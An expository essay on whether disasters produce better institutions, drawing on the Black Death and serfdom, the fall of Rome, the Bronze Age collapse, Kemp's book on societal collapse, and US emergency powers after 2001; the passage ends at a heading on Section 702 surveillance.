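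New Orleans also had help that Port-au-Prince lacked after its earthquake. The flood ruined the city, but the state government, 80 miles away in Baton Rouge, kept working, with its test records, courts and legislature intact. The federal government paid to rebuild the schools. Boston's landowners likewise had insurers, banks and a land registry to rely on while they rebuilt.

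## The Black Death in western Europe, eastern Europe and Egypt

Unlike the fires in Boston and San Francisco, which destroyed buildings but spared most of the people, the Black Death killed people and left fields, mills and roads intact. This outbreak of plague reached Sicily in October 1347 and crossed Europe and the Middle East within about five years. Over the next 150 years, serfdom declined across most of western Europe. In much of eastern Europe, peasants who had been fairly free later became serfs. Klein and Ogilvie (2018), in *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, describe serfdom as a system that forced country people to work for landlords, who also controlled their movement, family lives and market dealings.

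Historians estimate mortality from tax lists, wills, parish registers and tombstones because nobody counted the dead. In *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (2020), Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama put the average at about 40% across 274 places, mostly in western Europe. Other estimates are as high as 60%. England lost about 55% of its people and Italy about half, while the Low Countries, central Europe and Portugal lost between 20% and 35%. Mortality in Egypt was certainly high, but there are no reliable figures for the Middle East or eastern Europe, so the size of the shock there can't be compared precisely with that in western Europe.

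Within western Europe, death rates varied almost at random. Trento lost about 80% of its people and nearby Verona 45%, while Milan largely escaped. A city's size, crowding and access to trade did not predict its death rate. This makes the Black Death unusually useful for research, because if badly hit towns were like the others beforehand, later differences are probably effects of the plague.

### Why scarce labour can free people or bind them

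When fewer workers are available per acre, each one is worth more to an employer. Wages rise, and workers gain more from being free to move to whoever pays best. But a lord who can force people to work on the old terms also saves more than before.

In *The Causes of Slavery*, the economist Evsey Domar (1969) considered a country where good land is plentiful. A peasant there can farm alone and keep the whole harvest, so nobody will work for a landlord for less, and the landlord earns nothing from owning land. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together. A government that wants to support such landowners has to stop the peasants from leaving.

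Domar also gave a rule for when an owner will free his workers. Let P be what a worker produces and W what the worker costs, with f for a free worker and s for a serf. The owner gains from freeing the serf only if

P_f − P_s > W_f − W_s

A lord prefers free labour when a free worker's extra output exceeds the extra cost of hiring him. Suppose that each week a free worker produces two more bushels of grain than a serf, a serf costs six bushels to keep, and the free wage is seven. The free worker produces two extra bushels and costs one extra, so the lord prefers free labour. If plague raises the wage to twelve bushels, the extra cost is six and the lord prefers serfs.

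But W_s also includes the cost of holding people who want to leave. This might add one bushel where there is no town to run to and neighbouring lords send runaways back, so serfdom is still worthwhile for the lord (12 − 7 = 5). It might add five where towns need workers and neighbouring lords hire runaways without asking where they came from. The gap is then only one bushel (12 − 11 = 1), and the lord does better to pay the wage.

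Wages rise by the same amount in both places, so scarcity alone cannot predict the result. Domar admitted this and thought his hypothesis did little to explain what happened after the Black Death. It also fits poorly with England before the plague, where labour was plentiful and cheap around 1300, yet about half the population were serfs.

In 2011 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky built a model of labor coercion that includes workers' alternatives. In the model, labor scarcity makes coercion more valuable but also improves those alternatives, and either effect can be larger. Klein and Ogilvie used this framework in *Was Domar Right?* to study 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. On balance, villages with more land per worker had more coercion, though the effect weakened as land became more abundant. Domar's effect therefore seems to be real, at least in a society that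 already had serfdom.

### England's labour laws

English employers reacted within months. In June 1349, with plague still spreading and parliament unable to meet, Edward III's council issued the Ordinance of Labourers. It ordered able-bodied people under sixty who had no land or trade of their own to accept work from anyone who offered it, at roughly the wages of 1346. Workers who left before their term was up faced prison. Parliament complained that workers were ignoring the ordinance, and in 1351 it passed the Statute of Labourers. It fixed pay by trade, such as threepence a day for a master carpenter, and made workers swear twice a year to obey.

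This was plainly an attempt at entrenchment, with incumbents using the law to keep income they were losing in the market. It succeeded at first. Special justices toured the counties and fined workers, and Jedwab and colleagues judge that the limits held wages down in the 1350s but had less and less effect afterwards. Prices rose by 27% between 1348 and 1350, so labourers' real wages initially fell by about 20%. But the fines were low compared with what a worker could earn by moving, and many people broke the law and paid the fines.

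Employers also undermined the law. A lord whose crops were rotting would pay more than the legal rate, or take on another lord's runaway serf, while hoping his neighbours obeyed. Olson saw the same problem in lobbying groups. Domar adds that the plague probably hit some estates harder than others, so the lords who had lost the most workers wanted peasants to be free to move.

Serfdom declined slowly in England. There were about 2 million serfs in 1300, half the population, and about 1 million in 1400, or 35%. By 1500 only a few thousand remained. More than half of the drop between 1300 and 1400 happened because England had fewer people. If half the population had still been serfs in 1400, there would have been about 1.4 million of them. Most of the change in legal status therefore came in the fifteenth century, long after the first outbreak.

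The historian Mark Bailey studied 28 English manors and found that serfs gained their freedom mostly by leaving, and less through formal grants or open resistance. In 1381 rebels angry about a poll tax entered London and demanded an end to serfdom. Richard II agreed, then withdrew his promise once the danger had passed.

Parts of the emergency law lasted for centuries. In 1388 parliament required labourers who travelled to carry letters of permission. Magistrates kept the power to set wages until 1813, and English workers could go to prison for breaking a contract until 1875. This fits the ratchet effect, although the lords lost serfdom, which they had most wanted to keep. The descendants of serfs could move where they liked and defend their property in the royal courts, a large gain in the rule of law. They did not gain political rights, and in 1430 parliament restricted the county vote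 to men whose land was worth at least 40 shillings a year.

### Elsewhere in western Europe

Workers did not gain everywhere in western Europe. In Florence, the real wages of unskilled building workers rose by 87% in two years, but the city held down rural wages and fined people who left their farms. In Spain, which was already short of workers before the plague, real wages and output per head fell until the end of the century.

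Guilds, associations of merchants or craftsmen that limited who could practise a trade, seem to have grown after the Black Death, although under Olson's theory a shock this large should weaken organised groups. A database compiled by Sheilagh Ogilvie has 943 observations of European guild activity in the fourteenth century and 1,753 in the fifteenth. More records survive from later centuries, which may account for part of the rise, but the figures are no evidence that the plague destroyed the guilds.

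The plague also set off the worst massacres of Jews in medieval Europe, as Christians accused them of spreading the disease. At least 363 towns had a Jewish community just before the Black Death, and in about half of them the townspeople or their rulers killed or expelled that community. The people who robbed and murdered their Jewish neighbours sometimes lived in the same towns as survivors who used their new bargaining power to escape a lord.

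### Serfdom east of the Elbe

The river Elbe, which crosses Germany from south-east to north-west, roughly divides the regions where serfdom declined from those where it became stricter. *Pandemics and Political Development* (Gingerich and Vogler, 2021) cites historians who think peasants east of the river had been better off than western ones before the plague. Lords there had needed settlers and offered them good terms, including the right to sell their farms and leave.

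The peasants lost these rights late. Poland's parliament restricted peasants' freedom to leave their villages in 1496, nearly 150 years after the plague, and Hungary's bound peasants to the land in 1514. In Brandenburg and Prussia, lords added heavy labour duties during the sixteenth century. According to Domar, Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. By then, lords in western and southern Germany farmed less than 5% of the land directly with serf labour, while lords in much of the east farmed more than half.

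Russia's labour shortage had little to do with the Black Death. It arose after Moscow began conquering the Volga valley in 1552, when peasants fled there to escape high taxes and Ivan the Terrible's persecutions, emptying the centre of the country. The state paid the soldiers in its long wars with land, which was worth little to them without peasants to work it. Magnates favoured letting peasants move freely because they could lure workers away from poorer landowners, but Ivan and the civil wars that followed broke the magnates' power.

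Western European demand for grain made forced labour more profitable on Polish and Baltic estates. The political scientist Margaret Peters points to how rulers raised armies. Western kings increasingly paid for theirs with taxes and loans, while eastern rulers still depended on nobles to fight for them and gave the nobles power over the peasants in return.

The plague may still have contributed to later serfdom in the east. Dittmar and Bosshart, in *Political Competition and Economic Divergence*, compared German cities and found that those in the east and west had developed similarly before 1348. Afterwards, construction and manufacturing in the eastern cities fell by a third relative to earlier trends and to the western cities, and local self-government advanced only in the west. Weaker eastern towns gave runaway peasants fewer places to go, so when grain exports and war later made serfs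 more valuable, lords could hold them more easily. This account is plausible, but it makes the plague one of several causes, and for Russia probably a minor one.

### Irrigation in Egypt

Egypt's rulers, the Mamluks, were soldiers whom slave traders had brought there in their youth. In a 2005 book, the historian Stuart Borsch compared their response to the plague with England's. English farms depended on rain, so when workers died, farmers could abandon the worst land and produce more per person on the rest. Egyptian farms depended on the Nile flood, which villagers guided onto their fields through canals and dikes that needed repair every year.

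Much of the work of maintaining Egypt's irrigation system stayed the same however few people were left to do it. Suppose a district has 1,000 workers and needs 100 of them to maintain its canals. If 40% of the workers die, the share needed for repairs rises from one in ten to one in six. When the survivors cannot spare that many, dikes fail and water ruins fields or never reaches them. The harvest shrinks and more people leave, so fewer remain to do the next year's repairs. Some Egyptian farmers turned to banditry, which made the work harder. Real wages in Cairo fell between about 1350 and 1450, while English wages eventually rose.

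Landholders in England and Egypt also had different incentives. Borsch argues that English landlords lived on their estates and felt the loss of workers directly, so each competed for tenants. Mamluk officers mostly lived in Cairo and held a village's revenue only while they kept their posts. An officer who paid for a new dike might see his successor collect the benefit.

Egypt lost state capacity even though its government survived and the plague destroyed no canals. The canals were useless without enough people to maintain them. As in Haiti after 2010, a shortage of people who could do essential work made recovery harder.

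### Class power and small differences

In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner used the contrast between east and west to challenge the idea that population loss explained the end of serfdom. Both halves of Europe had lost people, he argued, yet serfdom declined in the west and strengthened in the east, so the outcome must have depended on the balance of power between classes. Western villages had long experience of defending common rights against their lords. Eastern villages were younger and often had a single lord, and their people had less experience of acting together.

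Brenner's argument explains why good legal terms did not protect eastern peasants, who had no strong organisations to defend them. But it is hard to measure the peasants' power except by whether they won, which risks making the explanation circular. The argument also does not fully fit England. If Bailey is right, most English serfs simply walked away from their manors, and the lords failed largely because they competed with one another for workers.

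Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, in *Why Nations Fail* (2012), call the Black Death "a vivid example of a critical juncture". They argue that eastern lords were only slightly better organised than western ones, and eastern towns slightly smaller. In their account, the plague magnified these differences until the two regions had opposite labour systems, much as the first few draws settle the mix of colours in Pierson's urn. Evidence from German cities supports part of this account, because the cities had similar economies before the plague but already differed politically.

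Timing is the main problem. A critical juncture is supposed to be short, yet eastern peasants lost their freedom 150 to 300 years after the plague, following wars, conquests and a boom in grain exports. Acemoglu and Robinson could reply that small differences need time to compound. That may be true, but a historian can find some small earlier difference behind almost any divergence. The theory would be more convincing if its defenders could say in advance which differences will matter.

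### German elections five centuries later

Gingerich and Vogler propose that the outcome depends on the share of workers who die. If a tenth die, lords can agree not to hire one another's peasants, and most will keep to the agreement. If half die, lords gain so much by hiring one another's peasants that the agreement collapses. Severe mortality should therefore end serfdom, while mild mortality should leave it in place or strengthen it.

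To test this, they gave each place in Germany a plague score by adding up the death rates of recorded outbreaks, giving less weight to distant ones. They then compared the scores with later outcomes, allowing for elevation, how urban the area was in 1300, and distance to the sea, ports, rivers and medieval trading cities. Towns with higher scores were more likely to introduce elections for a mayor, council or other local office between 1300 and 1500, though usually only men with property could vote. In some versions with more controls, the result just met or fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, partly because fewer towns had the necessary data.

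Gingerich and Vogler think that villages which gained control of their land learned to govern themselves by organising its use. Their main example is the duchy of Württemberg, in south-west Germany. In 1717 its small town of Wildberg had 95 public offices for about 300 households, and many ordinary men there had direct experience of running public affairs.

More surprisingly, the plague's severity was associated with national election results centuries later. In 1871 the German Conservative Party, which defended the privileges of landed nobles, won an average of 16% of the vote across electoral districts. Its share averaged 11 to 14 percentage points lower in districts with a plague score one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between districts. In July 1932 the same difference in plague score was associated with a Nazi vote share 3 to 9 points lower. Land was also more equally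 distributed where the plague had been worse.

One reason to doubt that the plague caused these differences is that no mortality figures exist for the easternmost areas. Gingerich and Vogler think this is because the outbreak there was mild, but the records may be missing. They got similar results from two other datasets that cover the east, but these record only where plague was present and for how long, not how many people died.

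Plague deaths, large estates and Conservative votes also varied broadly from west to east, so any other difference between west and east could produce the same correlations. When Gingerich and Vogler compared only districts that had belonged to the same territory before the plague, the link between plague deaths and land inequality disappeared, and the link with Conservative votes became less certain. They argue that this is a poor test because half of these territories contain three districts or fewer. Their main estimates for the Nazi vote also leave out religion, although Catholics, who lived mostly in the south and west, were much less likely to vote Nazi.

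*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) shows that unrelated variables can appear linked when neighbouring places resemble each other. Conley and Kelly scattered 250 imaginary towns across a square and gave each town two random values. The two sets of values were unrelated, but within each set neighbouring towns had similar values, as real neighbours do. A standard test should have found a significant link in about 5% of trials, but without a correction for the similarity between neighbours it found one in 38%. Conley and Kelly then retested 30 published studies that connect present conditions with the distant past, and only two results remained significant at the 5% level.

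Researchers still dispute another German finding of this kind. In 2012, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth reported that towns that attacked Jews during the Black Death were more antisemitic between the world wars. Joseph Francis recoded their sources and called the result fragile. *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2026) replies that most of the individual results stay significant with his coding.

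The plague's effect on town elections before 1500 is much easier to believe than its effect on votes in 1932, because the earlier effect had to last only 150 years, in places that largely governed themselves. An effect on the 1932 vote would also have had to survive the Reformation, the Thirty Years War, Prussian rule and the growth of industrial cities.

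## The fall of Rome and of the Bronze Age palaces

Some historians credit the fall of Rome with parliaments, modern science and the Industrial Revolution, though this link may seem even more doubtful than the one between the plague of 1348 and votes cast in 1932. Others see the ruin of the Greek palaces around 1200 BC as a step towards the city-states of classical Greece. In both cases a political order collapsed, and something arguably better eventually replaced it.

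### Europe without an empire

The last Roman emperor in the west lost his throne in 476, although the eastern half of the empire lasted until 1453. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that the fall needs little explanation, since all such empires break up sooner or later. He is surprised instead that nobody rebuilt this one. Rome had ruled more than 80% of Europe's people, and by his count no later European power held more than about 20%. He examines seven occasions when someone might have restored an empire on that scale, from the eastern emperor Justinian's invasion of Italy in the sixth century to Napoleon. He concludes that a small change in events would not have been enough to restore one on any of these occasions.

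China's Han dynasty ruled an empire comparable to Rome's and fell in the third century. But the Sui dynasty reunited China in the sixth century, and later dynasties reunited it after later break-ups. Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, therefore calls the decisive development in Europe a "nonevent", the failure to form a new empire. The comparison weakens the claim that Rome's collapse alone led to better institutions, because a similar collapse in China led to another empire.

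Scheidel's explanation of how disunity led to better institutions starts with tax. A new Chinese dynasty could revive the old land tax, but in western Europe the Roman tax system gradually disappeared, and kings rewarded their followers with land instead. When kings later needed money for war, they had to bargain with their nobles, the Church and eventually the towns, and parliaments grew out of that bargaining. The Church could also play rulers off against each other, which no bishop could easily do under a single emperor.

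Competition between European states meant that writers in trouble with one ruler could flee to another, and people with unpopular projects could look for support elsewhere. Columbus failed to persuade the king of Portugal to back his voyage, then found support in Spain. China's great ocean voyages stopped when the Ming court lost interest in them in the fifteenth century, because there was no rival Chinese court to pay for them.

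In a summary for the website Rorotoko, Scheidel writes that Rome's collapse "may well have been the best thing that ever happened to humanity". He acknowledges its harms, including 1,500 years of conflict within Europe and much suffering in the places Europeans conquered.

In *The Great Escape*, Turchin (2020) accepts that competition between states drove Europe's development, but he is not convinced that the division of power within each state, among kings, nobles, churchmen and towns, contributed much. He also mentions archaeologists who deny that early democracy was unique to Europe. If Turchin is right, Europe's disunity may have produced both its wealth and its parliaments, without the parliaments adding much to the wealth.

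Scheidel and Turchin both attribute Western Europe's disunity largely to geography. Mounted nomads from the Eurasian steppe threatened China's northern frontier for centuries, which pushed the farming states nearby to unite and pool their armies. Western Europe was too far from the steppe to face the same pressure. Turchin points out that all but one of China's unifications began in the north or north-west, near the nomads, although the land was richer further south. On this account, the fall of Rome had good long-run effects only because it happened in a region where empires were hard to rebuild.

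Koyama finds the argument fairly persuasive but says nobody can yet tell "how much it mattered". He adds that many parts of western Europe lagged behind the most advanced Asian societies for centuries after the two regions diverged politically.

### Life after Rome

The people who lived through those centuries mostly got poorer. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins (2005) disputes the recent tendency to describe the end of Rome as a quiet transformation. His best evidence is pottery, which survives in the ground when cloth and wood rot. Roman pots were well made and mass-produced, and they reached poor households as well as rich ones, sometimes hundreds of miles from the kiln. Western Europe did not have pottery this good, plentiful and widely distributed again until perhaps the fourteenth century, some 800 years later.

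*The end of the world as they knew it*, a Times Higher Education review of Ward-Perkins's book, describes how much was lost when Rome fell. One hill in Rome, Monte Testaccio, consists of the remains of about 53 million oil jars. After the fall, roof tiles and coins vanished from daily life, the population shrank to perhaps a half or a quarter of its Roman level, and cows got smaller. In Britain, potters stopped using the wheel for about three centuries.

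Ordinary people suffered because they had come to rely on trade. A farmer who could buy good pots from a distant workshop had no reason to learn to make them, and once the merchants stopped coming there might be nobody nearby who knew how.

In a 2019 study of human skeletons, by contrast, Willem Jongman, Jan Jacobs and Geertje Klein Goldewijk found that people got shorter as the Roman population grew and taller again as it declined. But diet and other signs of material welfare improved while people were getting shorter. The researchers attribute the change in height to disease, which spread more easily in a crowded empire with busy trade routes and slowed children's growth. If they are right, people grew taller after the fall because they caught fewer infections, and their height is little evidence of whether they had escaped a greedy government.

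There are other reasons for caution. Wealthy Romans often cremated their dead, so poor people may be overrepresented among the surviving skeletons, although Jongman and his colleagues doubt that this explains the pattern. Some of the taller people may have been migrants from the north. As after the Black Death, the population had fallen, so each survivor had more land, but measuring the survivors' gain leaves out everyone who died.

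State capacity fell sharply because kings without regular taxes could not pay for a standing army or a salaried civil service. Some peasants gained from this. Chris Wickham's *Framing the Early Middle Ages* (2005) argues that in parts of northern and western Europe they had more independence and paid less to governments and landlords, in some places for several centuries. But landowners gradually took over the local courts, and many of these peasants' descendants became serfs.

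Anyone who credits the fall of Rome with parliaments should also count medieval serfdom among its results. Serfdom came sooner and had much the same cause, weak kings who left power to landowners. It was not wholly new, though, since Roman law had already tied many tenant farmers to the land.

### The eastern Mediterranean after 1200 BC

The collapse at the end of the Bronze Age allows a better comparison, because it struck several neighbouring societies at about the same time. In the fourteenth and thirteenth centuries BC, the kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean and the Near East depended on one another. They made bronze from about nine parts copper and one part tin. The copper came from Cyprus and most of the tin from what is now Afghanistan.

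This network collapsed within a few decades after 1200 BC. The archaeologist Eric Cline, in *The late Bronze Age was the last time our world was this connected*, attributes this to a series of disasters that came too fast for anyone to recover. A drought lasted at least 150 years. Letters from the Syrian port of Ugarit contain pleas for grain, and Egyptian inscriptions describe attacks by migrants whom historians call the Sea Peoples. The network took up to 400 years to re-form.

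Cline's book *After 1177 B.C.* (2024) describes how eight societies fared after the Bronze Age collapse. An extract, *Resilience and Rebirth* (Cline, 2024), concludes that each developed differently. The Hittite empire, in what is now Turkey, and the palace kingdoms of Mycenaean Greece disappeared. Assyria and Babylonia kept their kings, gods and writing. Egypt survived but never regained its old power, and at one point three or four men claimed to be pharaoh at once.

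Two societies, the Phoenicians and the Cypriots, did well. After raiders wrecked Ugarit, the Phoenicians, who lived in ports such as Tyre and Sidon on the coast of modern Lebanon, took over much of the sea trade. They exchanged goods such as purple dye for silver from Sardinia and Iberia and spread the alphabet as they went, according to Science News' *‘After 1177 B.C.’ describes how societies fared when the Bronze Age ended*. Metalworkers on Cyprus turned to iron, and an iron industry spread across the region.

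Better institutions are hard to find among these survivors. The Phoenician ports had been small kingdoms before 1200 BC and remained so, though without Egyptian overlords. Assyria recovered most impressively, but it did so by conquering its neighbours and deporting many of them, which shows that a very resilient society can still treat its subjects terribly.

Luck accounted for much of the difference in outcomes. In *The real lesson from the first time globalization died*, Cline notes that Egypt, Assyria and Babylonia had great rivers to rely on in a drought, while the Hittites had nothing comparable. Assyria and Babylonia were also too far inland for the Sea Peoples to reach. Leadership seems to have mattered too, since the Hittite royal family split at a very bad time. None of this suggests that the societies most in need of reform benefited most from collapse.

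### Greece without palaces

Greece is the strongest case for the view that catastrophes produce better institutions. Before 1200 BC, palaces at Mycenae, Pylos and elsewhere collected goods and labour from the surrounding country, and their clerks kept accounts in the Linear B script. When the palaces burned, the script went out of use, and Greeks had no writing for roughly four centuries, until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet.

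The loss of Linear B probably did limited damage to knowledge, because the surviving tablets are mostly lists of sheep, rations, workers and taxes. Probably few people besides palace clerks could read them. Meanwhile, poets memorized and passed on the stories that became the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey*. The alphabet that replaced Linear B had about two dozen letters instead of nearly 90 syllable signs, so many more people could learn it. Cities later used it to display their laws in public.

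Publishers Weekly's *After 1177 B.C.* (2024) quotes Cline as writing that the end of the palaces "may have actually freed" ordinary Greeks "from a tremendous burden". He suspects that some of them cheered, or even joined in the destruction. He admits that most of the evidence comes from the richest 1%, so historians know little about what farmers felt. Archaeologists have found far fewer settlements from the centuries after the collapse, which means many people died, left or had fewer children.

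The fall of the palaces may have helped the Greek city-state emerge, because it left no king strong enough to prevent it. The Mycenaean word for a palace's ruler, *wanax*, mostly dropped out of political use. A lesser title, *qa-si-re-u*, which Mycenaean tablets give to local headmen, became *basileus*, the later Greek word for a king. Power had passed to men who ruled a village or a valley. From the eighth century BC, some of these communities grew into cities with written laws, councils and magistrates who served fixed terms.

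This is plausible, but the collapse did not determine which institutions followed. Sparta and Athens both developed after the palaces fell, and only Athens became a democracy. Even there, women could not vote and slaves had no political rights. Greek cities could also learn from their neighbours. They got their alphabet from Phoenicia, which they could not have done if the disaster had wiped out writing everywhere.

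### Kemp's case that collapse helped ordinary people

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes the broadest version of the argument in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He calls societies built on domination "Goliaths" and argues that they arise where rulers can seize storable goods such as grain, control the best weapons, and stop people from leaving. In his account, the rich then take more and more of the wealth and power, corruption spreads, and the state becomes so weak that a drought or an invasion can bring it down.

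Kemp thinks that life was often better for ordinary people in the periods after a collapse that historians call dark ages. *The Cost of Greatness* (Kilian, 2025), a review of Kemp's book, reports that his evidence includes taller skeletons from after the fall of Rome and collapses so quiet that the main change was that tax collectors stopped coming. Kemp also calculates that the average state has lasted 326 years and the average very large empire only 155.

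Other writers give him some support. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies keep adding officials and rules to solve their problems, and that eventually each addition burdens them more than it helps. According to Davies's summary of Tainter's view in *From Regions to the World* (2024), many people are glad to be rid of the whole system by the time a collapse begins.

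The evidence for Kemp's claim is uneven. Short-lived empires may well have been fragile, but their short lives don't show that anyone was happier after they fell. The skeletons may reflect disease, and in Rome's case the pottery and tiles suggest real poverty. Egypt is a counterexample, since Cline thinks ordinary Egyptians became poorer as the state declined. Kemp is probably right about some places and periods, and certainly right that historians have relied too much on what kings and priests wrote.

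The institutional gains he describes also tend not to last. Someone usually tries to restore the old empire, and in the Middle East and China new Goliaths have kept replacing the earliest ones up to the present. He still thinks a "deep collapse" could discredit rulers, make wealth more equal and "provide fertile soil for democracy to take root".

Kemp does not want a collapse to happen now. Rulers fighting to keep power could now use nuclear weapons instead of swords. Most Roman peasants knew how to grow food, while most people in rich countries depend on strangers for food, water and power. Earlier collapses were also regional. Davies likewise argues that a collapse of today's single world economy would be harder to recover from than any before it. After Rome fell, western Europeans could still relearn Greek science from Byzantine and Arab scholars.

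Kemp's remedy is to make societies more equal and democratic without a collapse. At a Stanford event in April 2026, he suggested that juries of citizens, briefed by experts, should have a say in decisions about dangerous technologies, according to Stanford News' *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse*. His book also proposes redistributing wealth through taxes, cancelling debts, and breaking up monopolies.

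Ted Trainer, reviewing the book for Resilience (*‘Goliath’s Curse’*, 2026), admires the diagnosis but calls the closing proposals "stunningly naive" because Kemp does not explain how anyone could carry them out while the rich control politics. The objection is fair, but Trainer's own plan has the same gap. He hopes for a "Goldilocks collapse", severe enough to end capitalism but mild enough for self-governing local communities to survive. He gives no reason to expect a collapse of the right size, and armed groups could seize the communities' food. Kilian finds Kemp generally persuasive but values the book more for changing how readers see their own society than for the accuracy of every claim.

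### Who was ready to take over

In Palladium's *Collapse Won’t Reset Society* (2022), Adam Van Buskirk argues that disasters don't reset societies. He notes that England's royal courts stayed open for most of the Black Death, adjourning only for May and June 1349. Heirs sued one another over the estates of the dead, and creditors pursued their debts. In 2019, under a decree Hitler signed in 1941, the German government was still paying pensions to foreigners who had volunteered for the Waffen-SS.

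Property and debts did disappear in France after 1789, in China after 1949 and in Cuba after 1959. Van Buskirk attributes this to the organised revolutionaries who had taken power in each country. He concludes that a disaster transforms a society only if some group is ready to use it, and that the people who benefit are often already near the top. Revolutions can also succeed without a physical disaster, as Iran's did in 1979.

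This fits much of the modern evidence. Louisiana's school reformers had a law and an agency in place before Hurricane Katrina, and Iraq's exiled parties had organised before the invasion. It also fits Rome, where Germanic kings, bishops and great landowners were already there to divide up the emperor's powers.

The argument works less well for slow changes. English serfdom declined mainly because individual serfs left for better terms, not because of an organised movement. Nobody knows of any organised group that planned the end of the Greek palaces. Van Buskirk himself calls the Bronze Age collapse the nearest thing to a reset on record, and adds that later generations remembered it as the end of a golden age. So a society can perhaps be transformed without anyone planning it, but the change takes far longer and nobody can steer it.

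### Counting the generations

The table shows how long people waited for the institutions that writers credit to these collapses. It takes a generation as 25 years.

| Collapse | Later development | Years | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek palaces, about 1200 BC | First Olympic Games, 776 BC, a traditional marker of Greece's revival | 424 | 17 |
| Greek palaces, about 1200 BC | Cleisthenes' democratic reforms in Athens, 508 BC | 692 | 28 |
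| Western Roman Empire, 476 | Townsmen join the king's assembly in León, Spain, 1188 | 712 | 28 |
| Western Roman Empire, 476 | English Bill of Rights, 1689 | 1,213 | 49 |

Over such periods, an early cause can easily stop affecting a society's institutions. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance that some unrelated event, such as an invasion or a new religion, sends those institutions in a different direction. The chance that the early cause still affects them is then about 24% after 28 generations (0.95^28) and about 8% after 49.

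Scheidel has a good reply to this, which is that disunity in Europe renewed itself rather than fading. Once several strong states existed, they allied against anyone who tried to conquer the rest, as they did against Louis XIV and Napoleon. This is the same kind of increasing returns that Pierson described, so the 5% figure could be much too high for political disunity.

But even if disunity lasted, it only made parliaments possible. The kings of León and England called assemblies because of their own wars and debts, and other rulers in the same divided Europe ruled without them for long periods. France's national assembly, the Estates General, did not meet between 1614 and 1789. Scheidel claims that the absence of empire was necessary for the modern world. That can be true even if the fall of Rome made good institutions only slightly more likely.

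A cause this remote can help explain history, but it is a poor reason to welcome a collapse. The Sui later reunited China, but nobody in 476 could have known that no lasting empire would do the same in western Europe. The people who bore the losses got nothing in return, and neither did their children or grandchildren.

Greece and western Europe are also the cases that writers remember because of what came later. The cities of the Classic Maya, in Central America, collapsed in the eighth and ninth centuries after years of drought, war and pressure on the land. Davies notes that a simpler society grew up further north in Yucatán, but the elaborate civilisation of the Classic period never revived.

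## Emergency powers after 11 September 2001

Al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people but left almost every United States official and tax record in place. Within weeks, Congress gave the president wide new powers. The government grew stronger, whereas the kings who followed Rome in western Europe could barely tax their subjects. The attacks are therefore a test of whether a shock strengthens those already in power when the state survives it.

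### The ratchet effect

The economic historian Robert Higgs set out his account of the ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He divided a crisis into five stages: normal times, expansion, a plateau, retrenchment, and a new normal in which government is larger than it would have been without the crisis.

Higgs drew his evidence from American history, above all the two world wars and the Depression. Federal spending rose from about 10% of national output in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, but was back near 12% by 1948. The case for a ratchet therefore rests more on powers than on spending. Wartime powers survived in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings, as Econlib describes, and New York City's rent controls date from the Second World War. About 4 million Americans paid income tax in 1939 and more than 40 million in 1945, and most kept paying after the war. People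 also got used to a government that did more. According to the Independent Institute, Higgs thought these legacies made government grow faster even in years without a crisis.

A wartime ratchet in government spending is hard to separate from ordinary growth. Suppose spending is 10% of output and would rise by one percentage point a decade anyway. A war takes it to 40%, and ten years after the war began it stands at 13%. One point of that three-point rise would have happened without the war. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still developed a larger government than the United States, so war can't be the main reason governments grew. Higgs is more convincing about particular powers, which researchers can follow one at a time.

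### American measures since 2001

Some of the ideas behind the new laws predated the attacks. Congress had rejected several of the surveillance powers in the 1990s, and a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman had proposed a homeland security agency early in 2001. The attacks made it politically possible to adopt both.

| Measure | Adopted | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
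| Authorisation to use force against those behind the attacks | 2001 | In force, with no end date |
| Authorisation to use force in Iraq | 2002 | Congress repealed it in December 2025 |
| Department of Homeland Security | 2002 | Permanent |
| Fourteen temporary sections of the Patriot Act | 2001 | Permanent since 2006 |
| Patriot Act section on business records | 2001 | Congress cut it back in 2015, and it lapsed in 2020 |
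| Section 702 surveillance | 2008 | Expired in June 2026, but collection can continue until March 2027 |

The 2001 authorisation let the president use force against anyone he judged to have planned or aided the attacks, or to have sheltered those who did. Only one member of Congress voted against it. It named no country, and presidents later stretched it to cover Islamic State, a group that al-Qaeda had disowned. The separate authorisation for the Iraq war stayed in force after that war ended. The House voted to repeal it in 2021 and the Senate in 2023, but the two chambers did not both vote for repeal in the same Congress until 2025.

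The Department of Homeland Security combined all or part of 22 agencies. It began with about 170,000 staff and now has more than 250,000. Bringing border, airport and disaster agencies together probably made the government somewhat more capable. But much of the department's work is immigration enforcement, which has little to do with the attacks, and in 2025 Congress gave its deportation agency about $75 billion on top of its usual budget. The department's growth fits the tentative conclusion of the legal essay *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* that terrorism is most likely to harm democracy by speeding up the growth of the state and by corroding politics.

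Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks. It set an end date for 16 sections of the act, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Other sections never had an end date, including one that lets agents search a home and tell the owner later. In 2013, only 51 of about 11,000 requests to use that power concerned terrorism, and most concerned drugs.

The section on business records had an end date, but the government greatly widened its use in secret. Intelligence officials used it to collect the records of most Americans' phone calls, and the contractor Edward Snowden exposed the programme in 2013. A federal oversight board then found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never allowed such collection, and Congress banned it a month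 later. The section lapsed in March 2020 because the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal.

### The end of Section 702

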